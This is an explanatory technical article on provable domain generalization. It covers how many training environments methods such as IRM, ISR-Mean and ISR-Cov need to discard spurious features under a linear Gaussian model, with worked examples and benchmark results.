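# Provable domain generalization from few training environments, and the assumptions that buy it

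## The setting: environments, spurious features and what is being counted

Domain generalization is the problem of training a model on data from several sources, such as hospitals, countries, cameras or years, so that it also works on a source it has never seen. Each source has its own joint distribution of inputs and labels and counts as one environment (many papers say "domain"). Unlike in domain adaptation, the learner gets no data from the new environment, not even unlabelled data. Ordinary training works poorly here because a feature can predict the label well in one environment but fail in the next, or its correlation with the label can reverse. A few methods come with a proof that they discard such features after a small number of training environments. Depending on the method, that number is two, grows with the logarithm of the number of unreliable dimensions, or equals the number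 of unreliable dimensions plus one. Each proof rests on an assumption about how the environments differ.

The standard example of a spurious feature comes from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019). Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a network can score well by classifying the landscape, but it then misses a cow on a sandy beach. Suppose that each country is an environment, and that 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on pasture and 90% in another's. The link between cow and grass is strong in both countries, but its strength differs. The landscape is therefore a spurious feature, meaning one whose relation to the label changes between environments. The animal's shape is an invariant feature, meaning one whose distribution given the label is the same in every environment. In *Robust Representation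 Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (2026), each environment is a hospital, the patient's pathology is the stable factor and the hospital's imaging protocol is the spurious one.

The change from 80% to 90% is the only evidence that grass is a spurious feature, and the usual practice of pooling the data destroys it. A single environment never contains this evidence, however many photographs it holds. *ZIN* (2022), a paper on learning invariance without environment labels, demonstrates the problem with two data-generating processes. In the first, the feature X₁ has a fixed link to the label, while the link of X₂ has strength 0.8 in one environment and 0.9 in another. In the second, X₂ has the fixed link and the link of X₁ varies between 0.8 and 0.7. The two processes produce the same pooled distribution of features and labels, because a link that is 0.8 half the time and 0.9 the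 other half looks exactly like a constant link of 0.85. An algorithm that sees only the pooled data therefore cannot tell which feature has the fixed link. Labelling the data by environment removes the ambiguity in this case.

### The linear Gaussian model

The guarantees for linear data build on a small model that Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, introduced. In environment e the model first draws a label y, which is +1 with probability η and −1 otherwise. Given the label, it draws two blocks of latent features from normal distributions,

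z_c ∼ N(y μ_c, σ_c² I), with d_c dimensions,

z_e ∼ N(y μ_e, σ_e² I), with d_s dimensions,

and the learner observes only a mixture of them,

x = A z_c + B z_e.

N(m, S) is the normal distribution with mean m and covariance matrix S, and I is the identity matrix. The block z_c holds the invariant features and z_e the spurious ones. The fixed matrices A and B together form an invertible matrix, the mixing map, so any coordinate of x may combine invariant and spurious features. Only μ_e and σ_e can differ between environments. The training data come from E environments, and the learner sees x, y and the environment's index for each example. This form of the model, with d_s for the number of spurious dimensions, follows *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2022). Rosenfeld and colleagues write d_e, and they prefer "environmental"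 to "spurious" because the label generates both blocks in the model. They also place no prior on μ_e and σ_e, so an unseen environment may have any spurious mean, including the exact reverse of those in training.

Both classes have the same covariance, so the log-odds of the label are linear in the features. Using z_c alone, they are

log-odds of y = +1 given z_c: (2/σ_c²) μ_cᵀ z_c + log(η/(1 − η)).

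This rule is the invariant predictor, the best classifier among those that use only the invariant features. It minimizes the worst-case error when the spurious mean at test time can be anything. A classifier fitted to training environment e would be more accurate there, because it would add the term (2/σ_e²) μ_eᵀ z_e.

Suppose the labels are equally frequent and the class means lie one standard deviation from the origin in the invariant block (‖μ_c‖/σ_c = 1) and two in the spurious block (‖μ_e‖/σ_e = 2). The invariant predictor is then right 84% of the time in every environment. The classifier that also uses z_e is right about 99% of the time in its own environment, but only 9% of the time in one where μ_e has changed sign. To generalize, a learner therefore has to give up about 15 points of accuracy on the training data.

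### ERM, IRM and the baseline of d_s + 1

Empirical risk minimization (ERM), the ordinary way to train, picks the predictor f with the lowest average loss over the pooled environments, (1/E) Σ_e R_e(f), where R_e(f) is the expected loss in environment e. In the linear Gaussian model, ERM puts weight on the spurious block whenever the training means μ_e do not average to zero, which is nearly always the case.

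Invariant risk minimization (IRM), the method that Arjovsky and colleagues proposed, starts from the observation that the best weights on z_c are the same in every environment, while the best weights on z_e, 2μ_e/σ_e², change. So IRM looks for a feature map Φ on which one classifier w is optimal in all training environments at once:

minimize Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, subject to: w minimizes R_e(v∘Φ) over all classifiers v, for every training environment e.

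If Φ keeps a varying feature, the best classifier on top of it should differ between environments, violating the constraint. The problem is non-convex and each constraint contains its own optimization, so in practice Arjovsky and colleagues replace the constraints with a penalty, which is λ times the squared gradient of each environment's risk with respect to the classifier. With only one environment, the constraint excludes no feature map, since some classifier is always optimal there.

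The environment complexity of a method is the number of training environments it needs to find the invariant predictor, given unlimited data in each. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that IRM's environment complexity in the linear model is d_s + 1, meaning that its global optimum is the invariant predictor if and only if E exceeds d_s. When E is d_s or less and the spurious means are linearly independent, some feature map satisfies the constraint exactly, keeps d_s + 1 − E spurious dimensions and has a lower training risk than the invariant predictor, so the invariant predictor is not the global optimum. Each environment after the first removes one spurious dimension, so with 100 spurious dimensions and five environments, 96 remain. When E exceeds d_s, the guarantee requires the spurious means to be in general position, meaning that they satisfy no accidental linear relation, and the variances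 to meet a similar condition. Parameters drawn from any continuous distribution meet both conditions with probability one.

The results of their own simulation closely match the theorem. They used three invariant and six spurious dimensions, with parameters set so that the invariant features allowed 71.9% accuracy and the spurious ones almost perfect accuracy on data like the training data. They then reversed the spurious means at test time. With up to six environments, IRM behaved much like ERM and failed badly under the reversal. With more than six, and occasionally with exactly six, it came close to the invariant predictor. However, training often collapsed to the ERM solution unless they tuned λ and the learning rate, a problem the theorem doesn't cover because it concerns the global minimum.

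d_s + 1 environments is a lot to require. Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues point out in *Iterative Feature Matching* that the standard image benchmarks PACS, VLCS and DomainNet each have between four and six environments, while the differences in style between those environments probably span many dimensions. Arjovsky and colleagues reported that two environments often sufficed in their experiments. One experiment used Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits tinted red or green so that colour predicts the label. Its spurious feature is a single binary attribute, and for d_s = 1 the baseline is two environments anyway, though the comparison is loose because Colored MNIST is not linear. The problem is worse when the mixing map is nonlinear. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor for this case that almost satisfies IRM's penalized objective and matches the invariant predictor on nearly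 all training data, but behaves like ERM in any environment whose spurious mean is far enough from those in training.

### Unlimited data per environment

All these counts assume infinite data within each environment. A learner can fail because it has seen too few environments or too few examples from each, and Chen and colleagues, like Rosenfeld and colleagues before them, make this assumption to isolate the effect of too few environments. With infinite data, the learner also has the exact class-conditional means and covariances (those of the inputs with a given label in a given environment), so it can check whether two environments agree along some direction by testing for equality.

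That exactness conceals how different the environments have to be. Two hospitals whose scanners differ by a hair count as two environments, just as two hospitals on different continents do, because general position rules out only exact coincidences. With finite samples the size of the difference matters a great deal. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, study a related Gaussian model with a continuous label, in which environments differ in how strongly the label drives each spurious feature. They find a critical sample size per environment proportional to

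d_c d_s / (E γ²),

where γ measures how far apart the environments push the spurious features. Well below this size every estimator has a worst-case error that stays above a fixed constant. Halving γ quadruples the data that each environment must supply. If γ is zero because the environments all have the same spurious link, no amount of data helps.

The formula needs the environments to vary in every spurious direction, not just strongly in one. Zhou and colleagues' sufficient condition for this requires at least d_s + 1 environments, the same number as the IRM baseline, although they note that fewer can be enough when the spurious variation is confined to fewer dimensions.

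Counting environments also ignores computing time. Zhou and colleagues construct problems with as few as two environments and a single invariant dimension in which an exhaustive search finds the invariant direction from a polynomial number of samples. Any fast algorithm that found it would also solve a sparse-recovery problem they take to be intractable. This result concerns worst cases and depends on that intractability assumption, which they do not derive from better-established ones. Proving that the data determine the invariant direction therefore does not prove that a practical algorithm can find it.

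Their Colored MNIST figures give a rough idea of the size of the finite-sample effect. With 500 training images in total, IRM reached 72.0% accuracy under shifted colours, compared with 82.0% for a model given grey images, which could not use colour. With 2,000 images the gap shrank to two points, 91.0% against 93.0%. But ERM rose from 69.0% to 90.0% over the same range, so most of the improvement came from having more images and little from the invariance objective.

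*How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (Zheng, 2026), a single-author preprint, addresses whether having many environments can make up for having few examples in each. It derives a requirement on the average number of examples per environment of the form a/E + b, which falls as environments are added but never below b. The derivation works backwards from an upper bound on ERM's error, so the floor b is specific to that bound, and a learner might manage with fewer examples. The result also concerns ERM's average performance, not recovery of the invariant predictor.

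### Three sources of a guarantee

The lower bound of d_s + 1 environments applies to IRM under a model that lets μ_e and σ_e vary freely, but it does not apply to every method. The guarantees examined here rely on three things that can replace the bound or avoid it.

- **Information beyond what IRM uses.** The class-conditional means and covariances contain more than IRM's constraint extracts from them. Wang and colleagues recover the invariant subspace from these quantities directly.
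- **Random shifts.** If chance has a hand in how environments differ, they are unlikely to conspire in favour of a spurious feature. Chen and colleagues add an independent random matrix to each environment's spurious covariance and match features in rounds. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, treat the environments themselves as random draws from a family and ask how many draws a learner needs.
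- **Known interventions.** Sometimes the learner knows something about what changed, for instance that each environment altered the mechanism of exactly one latent variable. Knowledge of this kind can help to identify the latent variables even when the mixing map is nonlinear.

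## Recovering the invariant subspace from class means

ISR-Mean, the simpler of two algorithms by Wang and colleagues, finds the invariant features by comparing class means across environments. (ISR stands for invariant-feature subspace recovery.) In the linear Gaussian model, the average input with label +1 in environment e is

x̄_e = A μ_c + B μ_e.

The first term is the same in every environment, so the class mean moves between environments along the columns of B, the directions in which the spurious features enter the input. Enough environments reveal all of these directions, and a classifier can then avoid them.

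### The algorithm and its proof

Let d = d_c + d_s be the dimension of the input. The algorithm has four steps.

1. In each training environment, average the inputs labelled +1 to get x̄_e.
2. Stack the E averages as the rows of a matrix M.
3. Run principal component analysis (PCA) on M. PCA subtracts the average row and finds d perpendicular directions, each with an eigenvalue equal to the variance of the rows along it.
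4. Keep the d_c directions with eigenvalue zero, project all the training inputs onto them, and fit a logistic regression to the pooled result by ERM.

The algorithm ignores the negative class because its mean in this model is −x̄_e, which adds no information. Wang and colleagues use only linear algebra to prove that, with unlimited data and at least d_s + 1 environments in general position, the algorithm outputs exactly the invariant predictor.

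Write μ̄ for the average of the spurious means μ_e. Subtracting the average row from M cancels the common term A μ_c and leaves

x̄_e − average = B(μ_e − μ̄).

So every centred mean lies in the span of B's columns. This span has d_s dimensions because the mixing map is invertible, and the centred means must span all of it. The E vectors μ_e − μ̄ sum to zero, so at most E − 1 of them are linearly independent. We therefore need at least d_s + 1 environments.

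That number is also enough if the spurious means are in general position, which here means affinely independent (no mean is a combination of the others with weights that sum to one). Any d_s + 1 affinely independent means have d_s linearly independent differences, so the differences span the spurious space, which B maps onto the span of its columns. Wang and colleagues require all E means to be affinely independent, which is possible only when E ≤ d_s + 1, because a d_s-dimensional space contains at most d_s + 1 affinely independent points. With more environments, the proof still works if some d_s + 1 of them have affinely independent means.

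Now take a direction v with eigenvalue zero. The centred means do not vary along it, so vᵀB = 0, and therefore

vᵀx = vᵀA z_c + vᵀB z_e = vᵀA z_c.

The spurious block has dropped out. There are d − d_s = d_c such independent directions v. Because A and B together form an invertible matrix, the d_c combinations vᵀA z_c are also independent, so they contain the same information as z_c. The joint distribution of z_c and the label is the same in every environment, so ordinary logistic regression on these combinations returns the invariant predictor.

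The algorithm keeps directions perpendicular to the columns of B, which need not be the columns of A. If the columns of A are not orthogonal to those of B, projecting the input onto the columns of A would retain some of z_e.

### A worked example with three environments

Suppose the mixing map is the identity, so x = z, and there is one invariant feature, z₁, and two spurious features, z₂ and z₃. The theorem then requires three environments, whose positive-class means we set as follows.

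| Environment | Class mean | Mean of z₁ | Mean of 2z₂ + 3z₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 3, 0) | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 2) | 1 | 6 |
| 3 | (1, −1, −1) | 1 | −5 |

With only the first two environments, the centred means are (0, 1.5, −1) and its negative. PCA finds that the means vary along a single direction, and every direction perpendicular to it has eigenvalue zero. These perpendicular directions form a plane containing both z₁ and the combination 2z₂ + 3z₃, whose mean is 6 in both environments. We cannot distinguish this combination from a truly invariant feature using the two class means alone.

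Keeping it makes the classifier much less accurate in the third environment. Suppose that every feature has variance 1 and the labels are balanced. The best classifier on the plane is then right about 97% of the time in the first two environments but only 25% in the third. A classifier that uses only z₁ is right 84% of the time in all three.

In the third environment, the mean of 2z₂ + 3z₃ drops from 6 to −5, so this combination is not invariant. The centred means are now (0, 7/3, −1/3), (0, −2/3, 5/3) and (0, −5/3, −4/3), and PCA returns eigenvalues of about 2.90, 1.55 and 0. The only direction with eigenvalue zero is the z₁ axis.

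The example also shows that step 4 can fail when there are too few environments. With two environments, a rule that keeps exactly d_c = 1 direction has to choose one line from a plane of equally good candidates, and it may lose z₁. Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues (2023), in *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, revised the step to find the spurious directions first and then keep everything perpendicular to them. When E ≤ d_s, they recommend removing only the E − 1 directions along which the means move. In the example, this removes (0, 3, −2) and keeps both z₁ and the false invariant. In general, d_s + 1 − E spurious dimensions survive, the same number as under IRM.

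### The same count as IRM

ISR-Mean does not reduce the environment complexity, and counting equations shows why. A spurious combination pᵀz_e escapes ISR-Mean if its class mean is the same in every training environment:

pᵀμ_e = c for all e.

In the proof by Rosenfeld and colleagues, a combination escapes IRM if its class mean is proportional to the spurious variance, because the best classifier weight on it is then constant:

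pᵀμ_e = c σ_e² for all e.

Either way there are E linear equations in d_s + 1 unknowns, the entries of p and the constant c, so a nonzero solution exists whenever E ≤ d_s. No method that uses only class means can do better in this model, because class means alone can't distinguish a combination with a constant mean from an invariant feature. To work with fewer than d_s + 1 environments, a method needs other information, such as the class-conditional covariances compared by ISR-Cov, Wang and colleagues' second algorithm.

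ISR-Mean is easier to compute than IRM. PCA reduces to an eigendecomposition, which standard routines solve exactly, and logistic regression is convex, so ISR-Mean, unlike IRM, has no bad local minima. ISR-Mean also needs no condition on the variances σ_e² because its equations don't include them, whereas IRM's guarantee requires them to differ between environments.

### What has to stay fixed, and what has to be known

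In exchange, the class means of the invariant features must be identical across environments. Suppose the mean of z₁ in the third environment of the example were 0.9 instead of 1. The direction with eigenvalue zero would then be 11z₁ − 0.2z₂ − 0.3z₃, which has the value 10.4 at all three class means. This slight tilt toward the spurious features would do little harm in environments like these, but an invariant predictor should work for any spurious mean. This one fails when the spurious mean is (22, 22) and the mean of z₁ is still 1, because the spurious terms then cancel the signal from z₁ completely.

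In this respect ISR-Mean is stricter than IRM. For example, one hospital may see patients late in the course of a disease, so its positive scans show larger lesions, even though a lesion of a given size indicates the disease with the same probability everywhere. IRM can keep lesion size because the best classifier based on it does not change, but ISR-Mean discards it because its class mean changes. A radiologist would want to use lesion size, although it is not an invariant feature in the sense used here. A change in the disease rate does not affect the class means, so ISR-Mean still finds the right subspace, but it shifts the intercept of the best classifier and so violates IRM's constraint. The pooled logistic regression would still need a corrected intercept in a hospital with a different disease rate.

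The algorithm also needs d_c as an input, unless the user infers it from the eigenvalues. With unlimited data, the user can count the zeros, because d_c of the eigenvalues are exactly zero, but with finite data sampling noise makes them all nonzero. In the example, with unit variances and 5,000 positive inputs per environment, this noise would give z₁ an eigenvalue of about 0.0001, far below the 1.55 of the weaker spurious direction. But a spurious feature whose mean moved by only 0.01 would be indistinguishable from the noise.

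Validation on held-out data from the training environments cannot determine d_s, because keeping a spurious direction usually improves accuracy on that data. For real data sets with two environments, Wang and colleagues set d_s = 1, the largest value that can be recovered from two means.

### More classes, fewer environments

ISR-Mean computes the mean of one class and leaves the rest of the data unused until the final regression. *Invariant Feature Subspace Recovery for Multi-Class Classification* (Wang et al., 2023) builds on this with an extension called ISR-Multiclass. Its model drops the assumption that the two classes have opposite means. Instead, each of k classes has its own spurious mean in each environment, written μ_ye for class y and environment e.

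The algorithm runs PCA separately on the E means of each class and keeps the E − 1 directions in which that class moves. It then pools the k(E − 1) directions, extracts the d_s-dimensional space they span with a singular value decomposition (a matrix factorization closely related to PCA), and fits a classifier on the perpendicular directions. The pooled directions can fill the spurious space once k(E − 1) ≥ d_s, which gives an environment complexity of

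⌈d_s/k⌉ + 1,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With 1,000 spurious dimensions and ten classes, that is 101 environments instead of 1,001. Even two classes nearly halve the count if their means are not mirror images of each other.

This saving depends on the class means shifting in different directions between environments. If a scanner adds the same offset to every image regardless of diagnosis, all the class means shift identically, and ten classes provide no more information than one. The 2023 paper's formal condition does not exclude this case, because it requires only that the means μ_ye span enough dimensions. The proof needs the differences between environments within each class to span them.

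For instance, let class 1 have spurious means (1, 0) and (2, 1) in two environments, and class 2 have (0, 1) and (1, 2). The four means span the plane, as the condition requires, and two environments should suffice according to the formula. But both class means shift by (1, 1) between environments, so the difference between the two spurious features still looks invariant. Drawing the means independently for every class and environment would avoid this problem with probability one.

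Wang and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data that fit this requirement, with two to seven classes, five invariant and five spurious dimensions, and means drawn at random for each class and environment. ISR-Multiclass reached the lowest achievable error with three environments for three classes and two environments for five or more classes, roughly as predicted. With more than five classes and fewer than five environments, ISR-Mean on a single class and ERM both had higher error.

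### Regression

The extension to continuous labels, ISR-Regression, uses a different model. The invariant features come first, from the same normal distribution in every environment, and the label is a linear function of them. The spurious features are also a linear function of the invariant ones, with coefficients that depend on the environment:

y = wᵀz_c + b,

z_e = W_e z_c + b_e.

Neither equation has a noise term. There is no class to condition on, so the algorithm takes the mean of all inputs in each environment and otherwise proceeds like ISR-Mean. The proof carries over and again gives d_s + 1 as the number of environments. The paper assumes d_s ≤ d_c, although Wang and colleagues point out that the method works without this assumption.

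The missing noise makes this result less useful than it looks. Consider a linear predictor with weights u on z_c and v on z_e that makes no errors in two environments. In each environment its total weight on z_c has to equal w, so

u + W₁ᵀv = w = u + W₂ᵀv,

and hence (W₁ − W₂)ᵀv = 0. If d_s ≤ d_c and the two matrices are unrelated, the only solution is v = 0. Ordinary least squares on the pooled data therefore finds the invariant predictor from two environments, fewer than ISR-Regression needs whenever d_s is above one. With independent noise in z_e it would find it from one, because the spurious features say nothing about the label that the invariant features do not already say. So the regression model lacks the central difficulty of the classification model, where giving up the spurious features costs accuracy on the training data.

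In Wang and colleagues' regression experiment, ERM nevertheless had higher error than ISR-Regression even with fewer than d_s environments, and IRM did worse than ERM. The likely cause is incomplete optimization, since the data contained no noise and the spurious features had 50 times the scale of the invariant ones. ISR-Regression matched the best achievable error with about d_s + 1 or more environments, though less exactly when there were at least as many spurious dimensions as invariant ones.

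### Tests on the Linear Unit-Tests

The main check on ISR-Mean's count uses the Linear Unit-Tests, a benchmark of small synthetic problems introduced in *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (Aubin, Słowik and colleagues, 2021). The benchmark has one regression problem and two classification problems, each with a scrambled version in which a fixed random rotation mixes the invariant and spurious coordinates. Wang and colleagues use both classification problems and their scrambled versions.

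Example 2 imitates the cows and camels problem. Five coordinates describe the animal and five describe the background. The background matches the animal in 95%, 97% and 99% of cases in the first three environments, and in 90% to 100% of cases in any further ones. The animal features determine the label perfectly, but their scale is about a hundredth of the background's, so a classifier needs very large weights to use them.

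Example 3 is close to the theorem's model. The label is a fair coin flip, and the invariant features have means of 0.1 or −0.1 in each coordinate. The spurious means come from a standard normal distribution, independently in each environment, and are typically several times larger.

At test time, Aubin and colleagues shuffle the spurious features across the examples of each environment, so they no longer carry information about the label. This is a milder test than reversing the correlation, but any classifier that relies on the spurious features still loses accuracy. An oracle trained on data with the spurious features already shuffled provides the target error rate. With three environments, none of the methods they tried came close to that target on Example 3. ERM and the penalized form of IRM both misclassified 47% to 49% of the test examples, hardly better than guessing, while the oracle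 made almost no errors.

Wang and colleagues kept five invariant and five spurious dimensions and varied the number of training environments from 2 to 10, with 10,000 samples in each. They repeated every run with 50 random seeds. On Example 3 and its scrambled version, ISR-Mean matched the oracle with more than five training environments, as the theorem predicts.

IRM and the other baselines needed more environments to match it, although Aubin and colleagues describe IRM as already approaching the optimum with about six. Optimization may not be the only cause of the difference, because the spurious variance in Example 3 is the same in every environment, which puts the problem outside the conditions of Rosenfeld and colleagues' guarantee for IRM.

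On Example 2, ISR-Mean matched the oracle with only a few environments, which seems to be fewer than its theorem requires. This is probably because only one spurious direction matters in this problem. The environments differ in how often the background matches the animal, so the class mean of the background moves along a single line. The other four background directions have mean zero in both classes and cannot mislead a classifier. Example 3 is the real test of the d_s + 1 count because its spurious means move independently in all five directions by construction.

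## Two environments are enough when covariances shift in every spurious direction

With two environments, ISR-Mean has only one difference between class means, and that vector exposes only one spurious direction. ISR-Cov, the second algorithm by Wang and colleagues, instead uses the difference between two covariances, a matrix that can expose all the spurious directions at once. This reduces the number of environments needed from d_s + 1 to two, regardless of the number of spurious dimensions, d_s.

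### Subtracting one covariance from another

In the linear Gaussian model, the inputs labelled +1 in environment e have covariance

Σ_e = σ_c² AAᵀ + σ_e² BBᵀ.

The first term comes from the invariant features and is the same in every environment. Subtracting the covariances of two environments therefore removes it:

Σ_1 − Σ_2 = (σ_1² − σ_2²) BBᵀ.

The algorithm has four steps.

1. Compute the covariance of the inputs labelled +1 in each environment, pick two environments whose covariances differ, and subtract one from the other.
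2. Find the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the difference.
3. Keep the d_c directions whose eigenvalues are closest to zero.
4. Project the inputs onto these directions and fit a logistic regression, as in ISR-Mean.

Wang and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the result is exactly the invariant predictor if the mixing map is invertible and σ_1 ≠ σ_2. If v is an eigenvector with eigenvalue zero, then vᵀBBᵀv, which is the squared length of Bᵀv, equals zero. So vᵀB = 0, and vᵀx does not depend on the spurious block. B has d_s independent columns, so exactly d_c linearly independent directions satisfy this condition, and the rest of the proof is the same as for ISR-Mean.

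This proof does not use the spurious means, so they can be identical in every environment, a case in which ISR-Mean learns nothing. Its condition on the variances is also weaker than IRM's. Two environments are the minimum for any algorithm.

For a small example, take one invariant and one spurious feature, and suppose the learner observes x = (z_c, z_c + z_e). Let z_c have variance 1 in both environments, and let z_e have variance 1 in the first and 4 in the second. The covariances, with a semicolon between rows, are

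Σ_1 = [1 1; 1 2] and Σ_2 = [1 1; 1 5],

so

Σ_1 − Σ_2 = [0 0; 0 −3].

The eigenvalues are 0 along the first coordinate and −3 along the second. ISR-Cov keeps the first coordinate, which is z_c. Step 3 has to rank the eigenvalues by absolute value because their sign depends only on the order in which we subtract the environments. Ranking them by signed value, from lowest to highest, would have kept the contaminated coordinate here.

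The covariances also show that 2z₂ + 3z₃, the combination that made ISR-Mean fail earlier, is not invariant. Its variance is 13σ_e², which rises from 13 to 52 if σ_e² rises from 1 to 4.

### A near-identical algorithm for general covariances

Chen and colleagues describe almost the same method in an appendix to their paper on iterative feature matching (Appendix C of the November 2021 preprint, Appendix D of the version published at the NeurIPS conference). Their model allows the spurious covariance to be any matrix S_e, where Wang and colleagues allow only σ_e² I. The invariant part still cancels, and the difference becomes

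Σ_1 − Σ_2 = B(S_1 − S_2)Bᵀ.

This matrix reveals the whole spurious subspace if S_1 − S_2 is invertible. The smoothed covariance assumption adds an independent random matrix to each environment's spurious covariance, which makes S_1 − S_2 invertible with probability one. This is because its determinant is a polynomial in the random entries that is not identically zero, and such a polynomial equals zero with probability zero. Chen and colleagues use this step without proving it.

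With general covariances, some spurious variances can rise while others fall, so a combination of spurious features can have the same variance in both environments. Suppose z₂ and z₃ are uncorrelated, and the variance of z₂ goes from 1 to 4 while that of z₃ goes from 4 to 1. The sum z₂ + z₃ has variance 5 in both environments, so a test that compared variances one direction at a time could mistake it for an invariant feature. Neither algorithm makes this mistake, because the covariance of the sum with z₂ − z₃ changes from −3 to 3, and the difference between the two covariance matrices has eigenvalues 3 and −3.

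The two methods differ mainly in how they build the classifier. ISR-Cov fits a logistic regression to the projected data from all environments. Chen and colleagues project the spurious subspace out of one class mean and one covariance, then compute the classifier directly by multiplying the pseudo-inverse of the projected covariance by the projected mean. With unlimited data from their model, this also gives the invariant predictor.

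In a footnote, Wang and colleagues say they noticed the algorithm in Chen and colleagues' appendix while finishing their own paper. They describe it as concurrent work and point out that the appendix was absent from the first version of the preprint. They also say that it relies on stricter assumptions than theirs. Chen and colleagues' model is stricter in requiring random covariances, but it also permits covariances of any shape, so neither model is a special case of the other.

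In the same preprint, Chen and colleagues state that when spurious covariances have the form σ_e² I, no algorithm can reliably approximate the invariant predictor from d_s or fewer environments. This does not rule out ISR-Cov, which assumes that two of the variances differ. The theorem concerns the worst distribution of parameters for a given algorithm, and that distribution may make all the σ_e equal. Covariances then carry no information about which features are spurious, leaving only the means to identify them.

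### What the two-environment guarantee assumes

The guarantee mainly requires that the invariant features have the same class-conditional covariance in both environments and that S_1 − S_2 be invertible, so that the covariance changes in every spurious direction. Any spurious direction in the null space of S_1 − S_2 cannot be removed, even with unlimited data. In both models, the invariant and spurious features are also uncorrelated given the label.

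In Wang and colleagues' model, the second condition requires the variance of every spurious feature to change between the two environments. It looks weaker because they ask only for σ_1 ≠ σ_2, but a single number sets all their variances. With 100 spurious dimensions, the model assumes 100 simultaneous changes of variance.

The first condition requires the spread of the invariant features to stay fixed, whereas ISR-Mean requires their means to stay fixed. In the earlier example of the hospital that sees patients late, ISR-Mean discards lesion size, but ISR-Cov keeps it as long as the spread of sizes among patients with the disease is the same as elsewhere. If a hospital instead measures lesions less precisely, the extra noise changes the spread of sizes but not the average, so ISR-Mean tolerates it and ISR-Cov does not.

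### Drifting noise in the invariant features

If the variance of the invariant features also depends on the environment, their contribution no longer cancels:

Σ_1 − Σ_2 = (σ_c1² − σ_c2²) AAᵀ + (σ_1² − σ_2²) BBᵀ.

Here σ_c1² and σ_c2² are the invariant variances in the two environments. When both brackets are nonzero, this matrix has no zero eigenvalue. The algorithm still returns the d_c directions with the smallest eigenvalues, but they are not guaranteed to be free of spurious features.

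The harm depends on the size of the drift. In the example with x = (z_c, z_c + z_e), suppose the variance of z_c rises from 1 to 1.2 while that of z_e rises from 1 to 4 as before. The eigenvalues of the covariance difference are then about 0.19 and 3.21. ISR-Cov keeps the direction 0.93z_c − 0.07z_e, which is nearly right. Like the tilted direction that ISR-Mean finds when an invariant mean drifts, this direction fails only if the spurious mean becomes very large.

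Now let the variance of z_c rise from 1 to 5 instead. ISR-Cov keeps 0.31z_c − 0.69z_e, which is mostly spurious. If z_c has mean 1 and z_e has mean 2 for the positive class, a classifier on this feature is about 92% accurate in the first environment. Its accuracy falls to about 1% when the spurious mean changes sign, compared with 84% for the invariant predictor. The classifier uses z_c with the wrong sign because the projection fixes the ratio of the two weights, and the larger spurious component determines the sign of both.

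Collecting more data does not help, because the drift is a property of the environments. A user also cannot easily spot the problem from the eigenvalues, because moderate drift looks much like sampling error.

### Variances that are too close

Any difference between σ_1 and σ_2 is enough with unlimited data, but sampling error can hide a small difference when data are finite. Suppose the learner observes z_c and z_e directly and has 5,000 positive examples from each environment. The variance of z_c is 1 in both environments, while the variance of z_e is 1 in one and 1.02 in the other. A variance estimated from n normal observations has a standard error of √(2/n) times the true variance, so the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of about 0.028, which is larger than the true change of 0.02 in the variance of z_e. The estimated variance will therefore often change more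 for the invariant feature z_c than for the spurious feature z_e.

Each environment would need about 250,000 positive examples for the change to be five times its standard error. This number grows with the inverse square of the gap between the variances, as in Zhou and colleagues' formula.

More dimensions make the problem worse, because step 3 ranks the eigenvalues of a whole matrix, and errors across many entries can add up along some direction. With 500 uncorrelated features of variance 1 and 5,000 examples, random-matrix theory implies that the eigenvalues of the sample covariance lie roughly between 0.47 and 1.73, although all the true eigenvalues are 1. A spurious variance that rises from 1 to 1.5 would be hard to tell from noise of this size. Step 1 does not prevent this problem, because it requires two environments with different covariances, and two sample covariances always differ,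 even when the true covariances are equal.

Because close variances make ISR-Cov unreliable, Wang and colleagues propose a more robust version, which they use in their experiments. It runs the first three steps on many pairs of environments, which gives one candidate subspace of dimension d_c per pair. It then averages the candidates using the flag mean, which finds the directions closest overall to the candidate subspaces. Ten environments provide up to 45 pairs, so the result can still be accurate if a few pairs are uninformative.

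Averaging over pairs should also help if the invariant noise differs in just one environment, because 36 of the 45 pairs exclude that environment. It cannot help if the noise differs in every environment. It also cannot help when there are only two environments, the case that makes the theorem striking, because there is only one pair.

### "Extremely brittle"

Chen and colleagues call their own two-environment algorithm "extremely brittle". They say it depends on very specific features of the data model, such as Gaussianity, and conclude that it cannot be extended to other settings, so they put it in an appendix and devote the paper to an algorithm that needs more environments. Their aim was to explain why methods that match feature distributions across environments work in practice, not to solve one particular model with as few environments as possible.

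The criticism of the Gaussian assumption is fair for the method as a whole, but the requirement that the invariant covariance cancel exactly is more fragile. The subtraction uses only covariances, so it finds the spurious subspace for any distribution in which the mixing map is linear and the invariant and spurious features are uncorrelated given the label. Gaussianity matters in the last step, where it makes a linear classifier the best one on the remaining features. A nonlinear mixing map would generally prevent this cancellation, because changing the spurious features could then alter the covariance of every observed coordinate.

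### Results on the unit tests

Example 3 of the Linear Unit-Tests by Aubin and colleagues cannot test ISR-Cov, because the spurious variance is the same in every environment. The true difference between any two environments' covariances is the zero matrix, so every direction has eigenvalue zero and the algorithm can only rank directions by sampling error.

Wang and colleagues therefore built a variant, Example 3′, in which σ_e is a random number between 0.1 and 0.3 for each environment. They kept σ_c at 0.1 and changed nothing else. ISR-Cov matched the oracle with two environments on both this problem and its scrambled version. The other algorithms, including ISR-Mean, performed much as they had on the original Example 3, where ISR-Mean needed more than five environments.

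This confirms the theorem under favourable conditions. Two random values of σ_e differ by 0.067 on average, a third of the range, so most pairs of environments are easy to tell apart. The invariant noise never drifts. The experiment therefore tests neither of the weaknesses described above.

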